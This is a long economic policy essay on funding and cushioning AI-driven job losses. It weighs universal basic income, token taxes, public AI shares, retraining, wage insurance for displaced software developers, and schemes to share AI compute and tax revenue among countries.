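Bandoch and Corinth (2026) argue in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* that a universal basic income would revive inflation. Whether it does depends on how the government pays for it. If the government borrows the money, people have more to spend while the economy produces no more than before, and prices rise. If it raises taxes instead, total spending grows much less, though rents could still rise in cities where housing is scarce.

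Faster growth from AI could make a UBI more affordable. In the extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues describe, the economy is about 35% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. In an economy of today's size, about $31 trillion, that would be nearly $11 trillion of extra output a year. They assume that current law would collect only about 15% of the extra income, because it goes to owners of capital, who pay lower rates than workers. That would raise $1.6 trillion a year, half the cost of the UBI. A 30% rate would cover all of it.

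### Income tax, profit tax or public shares

The table shows what each way of paying could raise today, if people and companies did not change their behaviour in response.

| Way to pay | Raised in a year | Share of the $3.24 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra 20% tax on all income that Americans report, about $15 trillion | $3 trillion | 93% |
| Doubling what the federal corporate tax raises | $450 billion | 14% |
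| 5% dividend from half of the largest AI companies | $350 billion | 11% |
| 10% tax on the worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $12 billion | 0.4% |

Of the four, only the income tax comes close, because it alone draws on most of the economy's income. It would weaken over time if AI shifted income from wages to capital, unless the government also taxed capital gains and profits more heavily. But higher taxes on capital discourage investment, and owners can move capital to another country.

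A tax on the profits of AI companies would currently raise very little, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported operating losses in their latest quarters. More of the profit from AI may go to chip makers and to the companies that use AI. The tax would therefore have to cover corporate profits in general, which would also remove the need to define an AI company.

Bernie Sanders's bill would get around the lack of profits by taking shares. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock, creating a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion that could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales (Fortune). A seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public. To pay every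 adult $1,000 a *month* at the same 5% annual payout, the fund would need about $65 trillion.

Even the smaller dividend is doubtful for now. Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion at its stock-market debut. A 5% yearly dividend on that would be $37.5 billion, more than half of the company's yearly revenue of about $68 billion. Unless profits grow enormously, the money would have to come from selling shares or borrowing. The public's dividend would also shrink if the companies' value fell, because the fund would own half the shares, although Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the loss and not the government.

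Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why public shares might still work better than a tax. A future Congress can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away the public's shares. People may see a dividend as their own income and not as a handout. And companies that try hard to hide profits from the tax office want to pay their shareholders. But politicians could use the fund to favour particular firms, and a government that depends on AI dividends might hesitate to regulate the companies that pay them.

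### How a token tax would work

Amodei suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, in a May 2025 interview that the blog post *UBI* (2025) summarises. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, set out how one could work. The AI company would add a percentage to each customer's token bill and pass it to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get some revenue. At 10%, an afternoon of agent work that costs $20 would cost $22.

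Their argument is that governments get much of their money from taxing work. An employee's wages bring in payroll and income tax, while an agent doing the same job brings in much less. Dynan and colleagues put payroll taxes at roughly 15% of the cost of employing someone. Suppose a person can do a task for $100, including $15 of payroll tax, and an agent can do it for $90 of tokens. The employer picks the agent to save $10, even though the person's work costs only $85 without the tax. A 15% token tax would raise the agent's price to $103.50, and the employer would choose the person.

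However, tokens are also a productive input, like steel or electricity, and economists generally advise against taxing inputs because the tax leads firms to choose wasteful methods. If the agent could do the same task for $80, it would really be cheaper than the person. A 30% token tax would raise its price to $104, so the employer would hire the person and waste $5. Cutting payroll tax would correct the original imbalance without that risk, but it would lose revenue instead of raising it.

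Irwin and colleagues try to avoid the problem by taxing only final consumers, so a business that buys tokens to make something else would pay no tax. But this exempts the software company that replaces a junior developer with an agent, which is the case that worries most supporters of the tax. The tax would fall instead on people who use AI for themselves, and Irwin and colleagues accept that higher prices could stop those who can barely afford AI from using it.

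Taxing businesses as well would still not bring many jobs back. In the earlier example, fixing the bug costs the firm $60 with a senior developer and an agent, and $135 with a junior developer using AI. The token tax would have to reach 1,500% before the junior was as cheap as the senior. At any rate governments are likely to consider, a token tax could therefore raise money but would do little to protect developers' jobs.

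A token tax would not raise much money yet either. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $118 billion a year worldwide, so a 10% tax would raise about $12 billion, or $44 a year for each American adult, if customers kept buying as many tokens. Using the two estimates of the price elasticity of demand, about 1.1 and 4.3, the total would fall to about $11 billion or $8 billion. Paying for the whole UBI from the same revenue would take a tax rate of about 2,700%.

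### How companies could avoid a token tax

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented machines buys no tokens, so it has no token bill to tax. The heaviest users have the most reason to do this. A firm with 1,000 employees that spends as much as Ramp's top 1% pays about $10 million a month, and a 10% tax would add $1 million a month. The eight rented chips in the earlier example cost $17,500 a month. The firm would need many more than eight chips and might get worse results, but the tax would make switching more attractive. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments could keep an international register of advanced chips to find such users.

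Taxing AI based on where the customer is stops an AI company from avoiding the tax by moving its data centres, but customers can still move their work abroad. An American company could give its programming work to a team in a country without the tax and import the finished software. AI companies could also move their headquarters, and the United States has previously threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the European Union, could resist that pressure better than one country.

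The tax office would also have to check the bills, because AI companies could report fewer tokens than they sold and outsiders cannot see reasoning tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud providers that run the models to keep independent counts. If those counts fail, the company would pay a standard rate for its type of model, and as a last resort it would have to open its systems to auditors. Irwin and colleagues concede that only audits would work today. A tax on the company's sales would be easier to enforce, because the tax office would need only the invoices, and it would also cover subscriptions, which have no price per token.

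A tax on computing operations would be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. Irwin and colleagues object that its revenue would fall as models became more efficient, even if they replaced just as much human work. But the tax they propose has the same weakness. It is a percentage of the price, so the tax on each token falls as the price per token falls, which it has done rapidly.

### Tokens instead of cash

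Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes a "Token Floor" for every American. The government would buy tokens in bulk, and each person could spend a monthly allowance with any approved AI provider. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI companies or from funds that now support telephone and broadband access. To show the need for this, Frazier describes a restaurant owner who has only a free chatbot, while her landlord, insurer and largest competitor have better AI.

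Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance should be. At $20 a month for each adult, it would cost $65 billion a year, 2% of the cost of the UBI. That is affordable, but $20 buys about one afternoon of agent work at list prices. A person given $20 in cash could buy tokens or something more useful. The main advantages of giving tokens instead are the bulk discount and the chance to learn to use AI.

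Altman's universal basic compute would give everyone a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Because people could sell it, its value would depend on the price of compute. In the economy that Restrepo models, where nearly all the gains from growth go to the owners of compute, a fixed share of all compute would grow with the economy, while a fixed cash payment would fall behind. That would not be true of a fixed number of tokens, which would have lost 41% of its value between March and September 2026, at the average prices that American businesses paid. Frazier also worries about giving one private company control over what every citizen receives.

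### How much a flat payment would help developers

The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, so a basic income of $12,000 a year would replace 9% of that salary. A developer with a mortgage and children who lost their job would still have to sell the house or find other work quickly. While employed, the median developer would be about $14,600 a year worse off under the 20% tax in the first table. The scheme is therefore poor insurance against losing a job, though the tax also supports people who never earned such a salary.

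The payment would mean more to a graduate who has never had a developer job, because they would receive the whole $12,000 on top of little or no income and wouldn't need a work record to qualify. This group matters because firms have mostly adjusted to AI by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing staff. The payment is still below the American poverty line for a single person, a little over $15,000, so most would need help from family or a job in another field.

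A UBI could also let more graduates accept badly paid training jobs. In the earlier example, AI cut the value of a junior's work so much that the firm could afford a salary of only $30,000. With a UBI, the junior would have $42,000 before tax. However, the firm might gain part of the benefit by offering a lower salary, since applicants would have another income.

A targeted payment could do the same for far less money. Anthropic's plan for responding to 10% unemployment includes monthly support for people who have used up their unemployment benefit and for new graduates who have searched for work without success. Paying a million people $1,000 a month would cost $12 billion a year, about what a 10% token tax might raise. The drawback is that applicants have to prove they are searching, and some who need help will fail to do so or give up.

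Laid-off developers need a different kind of help, because how much they lose depends on their old salary. Unemployment benefit is based on past pay, usually up to a limit, and wage insurance pays part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. Anthropic argues that if people are out of work for years, benefits should gradually move towards the same amount for everyone, because it becomes harder to justify basing them on past earnings. A former senior developer would eventually receive the same as a graduate who was never hired.

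## Retraining and wage insurance for displaced developers

Losing a job usually costs a worker more than the pay missed while unemployed. Most displaced workers find another job fairly soon, but LaLonde (2007) notes in *The Case for Wage Insurance* that people who spent many years with one employer often return to work on much lower pay. According to IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, the loss may last for many years. Long-serving developers are paid partly for knowing one company's systems, and that knowledge is worth little to the next employer.

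The case for retraining is that developers have skills they can use in other jobs. A developer who can no longer earn a living by writing code may still be good at breaking a problem into steps, testing results and explaining a system to people who don't understand it. A course could add what that person lacks for a job in security or data analysis. Many exposed workers also have the means to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 300 occupations on how well their workers could cope with a job change. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that rate above the median. About 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs.

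Automation can hurt existing workers more than newcomers. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, who found that telephone operators working when companies automated the job suffered, while later cohorts went into other professions. In software, by contrast, experienced developers have so far mostly kept their jobs, while beginners have struggled to get one.

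### General training programmes

The United States has trained unemployed adults for decades, with mixed results. The main federal law is now the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), under which caseworkers at local job centres decide who gets a funded course. In a government randomised trial under the previous law, offering people funded training on top of a caseworker's help had not raised their earnings after two and a half years.

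A separate programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), served people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for their courses and for up to three years of unemployment benefit while they trained. From 2009 to 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*).

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) compared workers whose TAA cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones. The investigators decided whether trade had caused each layoff, and it was largely chance which one a group of workers got. Hyman estimated that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

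*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), the official evaluation, was less encouraging. It matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants still earned less in the fourth year. But matching can miss differences that random assignment would even out. TAA workers came from firms in unusual trouble, since firms with approved cases shrank more than firms with rejected ones. Hyman's estimate is therefore more convincing, but the gain fades after ten years, well before a 35-year-old developer would retire.

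### Training for jobs that employers want to fill

In a sector-based programme, a local organisation finds out which jobs firms in one industry need to fill, screens applicants, trains them for those jobs and helps to place them. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants in total, three of which followed people for at least five years.

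| Evaluation | Fields | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest earnings gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing and others | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% in the seventh year |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 6 months of classes, 6 months of internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care | 1 to 3 years | None, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

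By comparison, Job Corps and two other programmes for young people raised earnings by less than 10% after three to four years.

The WorkAdvance provider most relevant to software is Per Scholas in New York, which gives 15 weeks of IT training. Its participants earned 26% more than the comparison group in the second year. Over five years they gained $28,661 each, for a net cost of $4,459. But one of the other three WorkAdvance providers had little effect on earnings, so working with employers does not guarantee higher earnings.

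These programmes raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid jobs. Their effect on employment faded within a few years, but the effect on pay lasted. Eighteen months after the lottery, 46% of Year Up's applicants had jobs paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the comparison group.

Katz and colleagues give several reasons for this success. An outside organisation can teach skills that firms neglect for fear that rivals will poach the workers they train. Its staff also vouch for applicants whom employers would otherwise ignore. The courses seem to matter too. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed people in jobs quickly but later moved towards training them first, which is some evidence that job placement alone was not enough.

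Applicants had to show up for interviews and meet minimum standards in reading and mathematics. Everyone in the lottery had passed this screening, so it does not explain the measured gains, but the results describe only people who could pass it. A government that opened such a programme to everyone should expect smaller gains.

A trained person may also take a job that someone else would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment with job-search help in which this happened often where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes try to avoid the problem by training people for growing occupations. Entry-level programming was growing when the trials took place, but it is unclear whether it still is.

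### Retraining people who already have degrees

Most participants in the sector trials had low incomes and no college degree. A developer displaced from a $133,000 job, the median for American developers, already had the kind of career that Per Scholas and Year Up try to lead people into, so there is little reason to expect a 26% gain from a 15-week IT course.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared about 108,000 people who trained under WIOA with similar people who received only help with job search. For people from AI-exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,470 a quarter. People who trained for another AI-intensive job gained 29% less than those who trained for more general work.

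In the latest version of their paper, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues find that the gain for workers exposed to AI rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of it to people moving into less exposed occupations.

That is encouraging, but the study has weaknesses. Caseworkers chose who could train, so the trainees may have been more promising than their matches. The 2025 version also included only people with earnings in every quarter measured before and after the programme, so it left out anyone who trained and then found no work. And the trainees were not much like developers. They earned an average of about $40,000 a year before training, and Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the most common exposed jobs.

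*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which covers 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023, has less encouraging results. It finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. Some of the wage gains may be recovery from an unusually bad year. The two studies can be reconciled, because only a small share of the people in the larger one received formal training. Together they suggest that training can work but that the American system seldom provides it.

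A developer who retrains can lose more in pay than the course costs. Suppose a laid-off developer can take a $90,000 job now or train full time for six months first. Training then costs $45,000 in lost pay, even if the course is free. If it raises later pay by $3,000 a quarter, earning that back takes almost four years. A developer might gain more from training than a clerk, but many of the occupations least exposed to AI pay less than software.

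The new occupation may not stay safe for four years either. A programmer who switched to software testing or data analysis in 2023 took up work that agents now do well. Hyman, Kovak and Leive note that retraining requires people to foresee which industries will grow, and even researchers who measure AI exposure disagree about that.

Coding boot camps, which are short, intensive programming courses, have the same problem because they mostly teach the codified knowledge that AI now supplies. They are about as long as the Per Scholas programme, but those that charge fees and have no ties to employers lack much of what seems to make the sector programmes work. Katz and colleagues also cite research that found low and possibly negative returns to attending private, for-profit colleges.

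### Subsidised first jobs

A graduate no firm has hired needs experience more than another course. Year Up is the closest tested model, since half of its one-year program is an internship. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* recommends that governments support apprenticeships and training partnerships with private firms, which had the highest success rates in its data. But employers choose their apprentices, so some of that success probably reflects the people they chose.

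In the earlier apprenticeship example, the firm with AI loses $60,000 on a junior over two years at the original salary, so a subsidy of $30,000 a year would make the junior worth hiring. If firms would have hired four out of every ten subsidised juniors anyway, each additional job costs the government $100,000.

In the bug-fix example, the subsidy would have to be much larger. The junior was worth hiring only at $2.50 an hour, so the government would have to pay $37.50 of the $40 wage. It would in effect be paying for the junior's education, which might still be worthwhile if the industry needs experienced developers in ten years. Subsidized juniors can also end up doing tasks nobody needs and learning little. The government would reduce that risk by paying part of the subsidy only if the junior passes an independent assessment or is still employed a year later.

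### Schemes under way in 2026

The American government has mostly added AI to its existing training programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026) describes new "Rapid Reskill" grants, which the department announced in June. Earlier grants of this type went to places where a specific event, such as a mass layoff, had occurred. The new grants count the economic change that AI is causing everywhere as the qualifying event, and neither the layoff nor the new job has to involve AI.

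That rule avoids having to determine what caused a layoff. TAA's investigators had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and they could demand confidential company records. Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder still. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about training and better data. It questions whether the measurement they require is reliable.

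*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill from October that would extend unemployment benefits to more kinds of workers and support AI retraining. The bill would also allow 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax AI companies to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

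Private money is also going into training. Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit, started in June with more than $500 million for education and training. At Year Up's net cost of $23,135 per person, $500 million would train about 22,000 people. The Star's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft have joined an effort led by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary.

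Ireland will spend €150 million over three years on retraining for AI. Its recruiters' federation had asked the government to use the training fund's surplus, which the federation put at about €1.8 billion (Kitson (2026), in *Recruiters welcome Budget investment for AI skills*). Singapore has done more to pay people while they look for work. In April 2025 it introduced support of up to S$6,000 over six months for people who lose their jobs involuntarily, if they take steps such as training or applying for jobs. But only people who earned S$5,000 a month or less qualify, which excludes many developers.

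### The objection that retraining shifts the burden to workers

Critics of retraining object that it makes displaced workers responsible for a change they did not choose. Workers give up pay, guess which occupation will last and take the blame if they guess wrong, while employers keep the savings. Thorbecke (2026), in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, argues that if upskilling is meant to be a bridge to an AI future, it has to lead somewhere. A Miami Herald column calls the usual advice "maddeningly vague" and quotes a consulting firm that recommends "AI fluency" and qualities such as creativity and ethical judgement. The column says this is not a plan for someone who has just lost a job.

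The objection is strongest against general courses. Sector programmes partly avoid it because their staff and employers choose the occupation together before anyone enrols, but the programmes still depend on employers having jobs to fill.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Workers would encounter a union when they lost a job and could organise to influence how employers use AI. Unlike a retraining course, this addresses the balance of power between workers and employers, but it would require a large change in American law and take years to build.

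### How wage insurance works

From 2009, TAA offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over as an alternative to training. It paid half the gap between the old and new wage for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, and only if the new job paid $50,000 or less. A worker whose wage fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

The same rules would do little for a developer. The table shows what two years of wage insurance would pay with and without the limits.

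| Old salary | New salary | Half the gap for two years | Payment under TAA's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $133,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 | $10,000 |
| $133,000 | $90,000 | $43,000 | $0 |

Removing the limits would protect developers, but the largest payments would go to people who used to earn the most. Paying $43,000 each to 100,000 developers would cost $4.3 billion. A displaced cashier might reasonably ask why a former developer who now earns $90,000 needs help.

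### What the American programme achieved

Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied 76,500 workers who had lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with similar people just under 50, who could not get wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could make people stop working, so they subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had failed.

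Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect was gone after four. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total than ineligible workers, who averaged $68,630, not counting the insurance payments. They had also spent about four months less out of work.

Wage insurance makes lower-paid offers more attractive, so people look harder for work and accept a job sooner. One study found that accepting sooner did not reduce their pay or job quality, possibly because employers make worse offers to people who have been out of work for a long time. The extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost of the insurance.

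The effects were similar for people with different levels of education, which is a reason to think that developers would respond too. However, the programme covered people aged about 50, and it did not make them more likely to change industry. Wage insurance could therefore get developers back to work without moving them out of software. Graduates who have never had a job would get nothing, because they have no previous wage to insure.

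Earlier trials abroad found much smaller effects. Canada paid 75% of the gap between old and new wages but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job. Few people took part in either scheme. Canada's deadline would have excluded more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work, because they took longer than 26 weeks.

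Several proposals would extend wage insurance to workers displaced by AI. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* combines it with longer unemployment benefits and retraining, and reserves an income guarantee in case jobs stay scarce. The Carnegie Endowment recommends pilot programs, and Litan sets out a costed plan in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

A pilot may not show what happens at full scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people who claimed unemployment benefit were eligible for TAA's scheme, and employers did not know which applicants were. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same three researchers, warns that in a larger programme employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would top them up. The two-year limit also relies on a person's pay recovering. If cheaper tokens keep lowering what developers can charge,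 the payments will stop while the gap between the old and new salary is still growing.

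## Proposals to share AI access among countries

Wage insurance, retraining and a universal basic income all need a government that can pay for them. The American proposals draw on the profits, shares or revenue of American AI companies, and most countries have no comparable companies. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems. Kenya, for example, has hardly any AI profits it could tax to fund a token allowance.

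### Splitting the tax on a sale

A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. T20 South Africa's *Taxing the AI revolution* points out that an AI company can earn money from users on every continent while running everything from a few servers. Some governments have changed their laws to treat such a company as present, but they must still decide how much of its profit to tax. The usual rules assign profit to where a company has staff, assets or risks. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, explains that this may leave the customer's country with little or no profit to tax.

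Alternatively, a country can tax the payment. Suppose a Kenyan firm buys $100 of tokens from an American company, and Kenya makes the firm send $10 to the Kenyan tax office and $90 to the seller. If the United States lets the seller subtract the $10 from its American tax bill, the two countries split the tax. The seller normally cannot subtract more than the American tax on the same income, which is 21% of the profit.

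| Seller's profit on the $100 | American tax before the credit | Kenya collects | United States keeps | Extra cost to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $12.60 | $10 | $2.60 | $0 |
| $20 | $4.20 | $10 | $0 | $5.80 |
| None | $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 |

Loss-making companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closest to the last row. They would probably try to recover the $10 by charging Kenyan customers more.

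Governments are negotiating a United Nations tax convention with a protocol on services sold across borders. The July 2026 draft would let both the seller's and the buyer's countries tax the income, with a maximum rate for the buyer's country. The draft's examples of digital services include cloud computing but not AI, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). But the list is open-ended, and the definition covers anything sold over the internet with minimal human involvement, which describes AI tokens well.

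The negotiators have not agreed on the maximum rate. The draft would let a seller choose to pay tax on its net profit instead of its sales, so an AI company that makes a loss could probably pay nothing. PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) describes major differences remaining in August. The latest round of talks began in Nairobi on 30 November, and the final text is due in September 2027.

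The United States has left the talks. The protocol would apply only to residents of countries that join, so it would cover an American AI company only if the company sold through a subsidiary in one of them. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from the tax and development research centre ICTD, also explains why some poor countries may hesitate to sign. Tax treaties cover only 11% of the services that low-income countries import, compared with 83% for high-income countries. Low-income countries can therefore mostly set their own rates today, and the protocol would cap them. In return, the seller's country would credit the tax, making local customers less likely to end up paying it.

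### The dispute over digital services taxes

More than a dozen countries charge digital services taxes without waiting for a treaty. These taxes take a percentage of what the largest online companies, most of them American, earn from local users. On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threat came a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that Brussels did not give way.

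A small country has much less room to refuse. If 100,000 of its developers each pay $20 a month for an AI plan, they spend $24 million a year. A 10% tax on that would raise $2.4 million, enough to buy the plan for 10,000 developers for a year. If the country sells $500 million of goods to the United States, it would risk far more in exports than it could collect from the tax.

A value-added tax (VAT) is a safer way to collect money from AI use. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposes digital services taxes, counts 101 countries that already charge VAT or a similar tax on cross-border online sales. Local and foreign sellers pay the same rate, so Washington would find it harder to call the tax an attack on American companies. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose works much like a VAT. Customers bear most of the cost of both taxes, so a government that taxes tokens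 to pay for a token allowance is partly charging the people it wants to help.

These taxes would raise little in a country that uses little AI. Proposals to share AI access therefore mostly depend on outside money or on a national government large enough to pay for the access itself.

### Subsidised compute in India

India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with the largest share going to compute. The government pays for a shared pool of AI chips, decides who can use them and sets the price, which is subsidised for Indian start-ups, researchers and universities. Brookings puts the pool at about 18,000 chips. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), a summary of a session held in February, gives the target as more than 38,000. At the same session, the Indian official Saurabh Garg described a proposed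 platform called Maitri, through which countries would share access to AI resources.

Even with 38,000 chips, the pool has only one for every 157 people in India's technology industry, too few to supply them all with everyday coding agents. It is more useful to a start-up that wants to train a Tamil speech model or a university group that could not otherwise afford to run experiments. The pool can run open-weight models, but not the frontier models that most developers want.

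Few poor countries could copy the scheme alone, because a country with a few hundred AI researchers would struggle to make full use of a large pool of chips. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing deals with this by sharing its publicly owned machines with researchers across southern Africa.

### Data centres and investment in Africa

Private companies are building most of the new AI compute in Africa. TeckNexus' *African AI Data Centres* describes the technology company Cassava's plans for five AI facilities in different African markets, after it worked with Nvidia on one in South Africa. Another company, Stratos Lab, is putting 400 Nvidia chips into a South African AI cloud. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* describes buying the chips as the easier part of the job, and Stratos Lab's partners name power, cooling and hardware delivery times as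 the bottlenecks.

The largest public plan is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and UNDP launched in February 2026. They want to direct $1 billion a year for ten years into AI projects, such as spoken advice for farmers and decision support in clinics. UNDP (2026) says work will start in five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In October, the two organisations were still meeting to move the initiative "from launch to delivery".

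UNDP describes its role as "orchestrating" the $10 billion, which means bringing together money from governments, development banks and private investors rather than giving a grant. These funders might have spent some of the money on similar projects anyway. The initiative also claims that it can contribute to 25 million jobs, which works out at $400 per job. Even if all the money went to compute, which is not the plan, it would take 30 years to fill the $30 billion gap in African compute investment identified in a report that UNDP supported.

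### A United Nations fund

On 19 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target is $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN Geneva (2026)).

A $3 billion fund would provide about 40 cents for each of the roughly 7 billion people in developing countries, or a year of a $20-a-month plan for 12.5 million people. It could substantially help a few thousand universities, hospitals and public agencies, but it could not pay for the AI use of whole populations. The $3 billion is also only a target, and the fund would depend on governments and companies renewing their contributions.

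The UN has made more progress on low-cost cooperation. Fourteen countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, have nominated institutions to a network for sharing training and expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The General Assembly has also set up an independent scientific panel on AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* argues that a panel with a strictly scientific mandate cannot settle how a state should build compute or attract private investment, because these are political questions.

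### Lower prices, as with medicines

A panel that discussed a global alliance for compute took Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as one of its models (Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*). Gavi uses donors' money to buy vaccines in bulk for poor countries, where drug companies often sell the same medicine for much less. So far the compute alliance is an idea under discussion, with no budget.

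Medicines are an imperfect comparison for tokens. Most of the cost of a medicine is research, and an extra pill costs very little to make. If a pill sells for $20 in Germany and costs $1 to make, the company still earns money by selling it for $2 in Kenya. An AI plan that sells for $20 might cost $10 to serve, because every answer uses chips and electricity. The company would lose money at any price below $10 unless a donor paid the difference. If chips remain scarce, as Leicht expects, a discounted token can also replace one that another customer would have bought at full price.

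Medicines sold at a discount in poorer countries can be resold in rich ones, and so can AI access. A reseller could buy tokens at the Kenyan price and sell them in London. To prevent this, the company would have to check where its customers are, which would make signing up harder for honest users too.

AI companies already offer some lower prices voluntarily. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. But a developer running agents would soon reach the plan's usage limit.

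### Small models on cheap devices

The World Bank promotes "small AI", such as phone apps for farmers. This is the cheapest proposal and has the most evidence behind it. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes work by the UN's scientific panel, reports documented benefits from AI built for specific tasks in health and farming.

The phone itself can still be too expensive. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that Twist, an investor-backed company, has expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones, tablets and laptops for voice AI that works offline. One partner would be Crane AI Labs, which develops AI for African languages and has used a European supercomputer to process Luganda.

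Language is a harder problem because AI still performs worse in many languages with little text online. In some of these languages, users can also get around its safety protections more easily, according to the UNIN summary. A health app that gives good advice in English may give bad advice in Luganda, and the developers may not notice unless native speakers help test it.

Small AI does little for software developers, so a country could run a very successful programme for farmers and still lose its software exports.

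### Own the compute or buy the tokens

People who want each country to own compute mainly cite security. United Nations University's *Africa's artificial intelligence future needs local roots* says that local data centres can keep services running through cable cuts and geopolitical tensions, and that they create skilled jobs. Opponents reply that data centres are an expensive way to get tokens.

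The costs can be compared roughly for the country with 100,000 developers. If an AI data centre costs $40 million per megawatt including chips, in line with recent industry estimates, and the equipment lasts five years, a 100-megawatt centre costs $4 billion to build, or $800 million a year. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $88 million a year.

| What the country pays for | Cost per year |
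|---|---|
| A $20 monthly plan for every developer | $24 million |
| A $100 monthly plan for every developer | $120 million |
| One 100-megawatt data centre, before staff, repairs and interest | $890 million |
| $4,000 of tokens a month for every developer | $4.8 billion |

At today's plan prices, buying is clearly cheaper. The data centre pays off only if each developer would otherwise use more than about $740 of tokens a month and the centre can serve that much use. It could also serve hospitals, banks and government offices, which would spread the cost. But it would run open-weight models, so developers who need a frontier model would still pay a foreign company.

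Owning data centres also keeps less money in the country than it might seem to, because the chips are imported and, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment*, so is most of the labour needed to install data centres in Africa.

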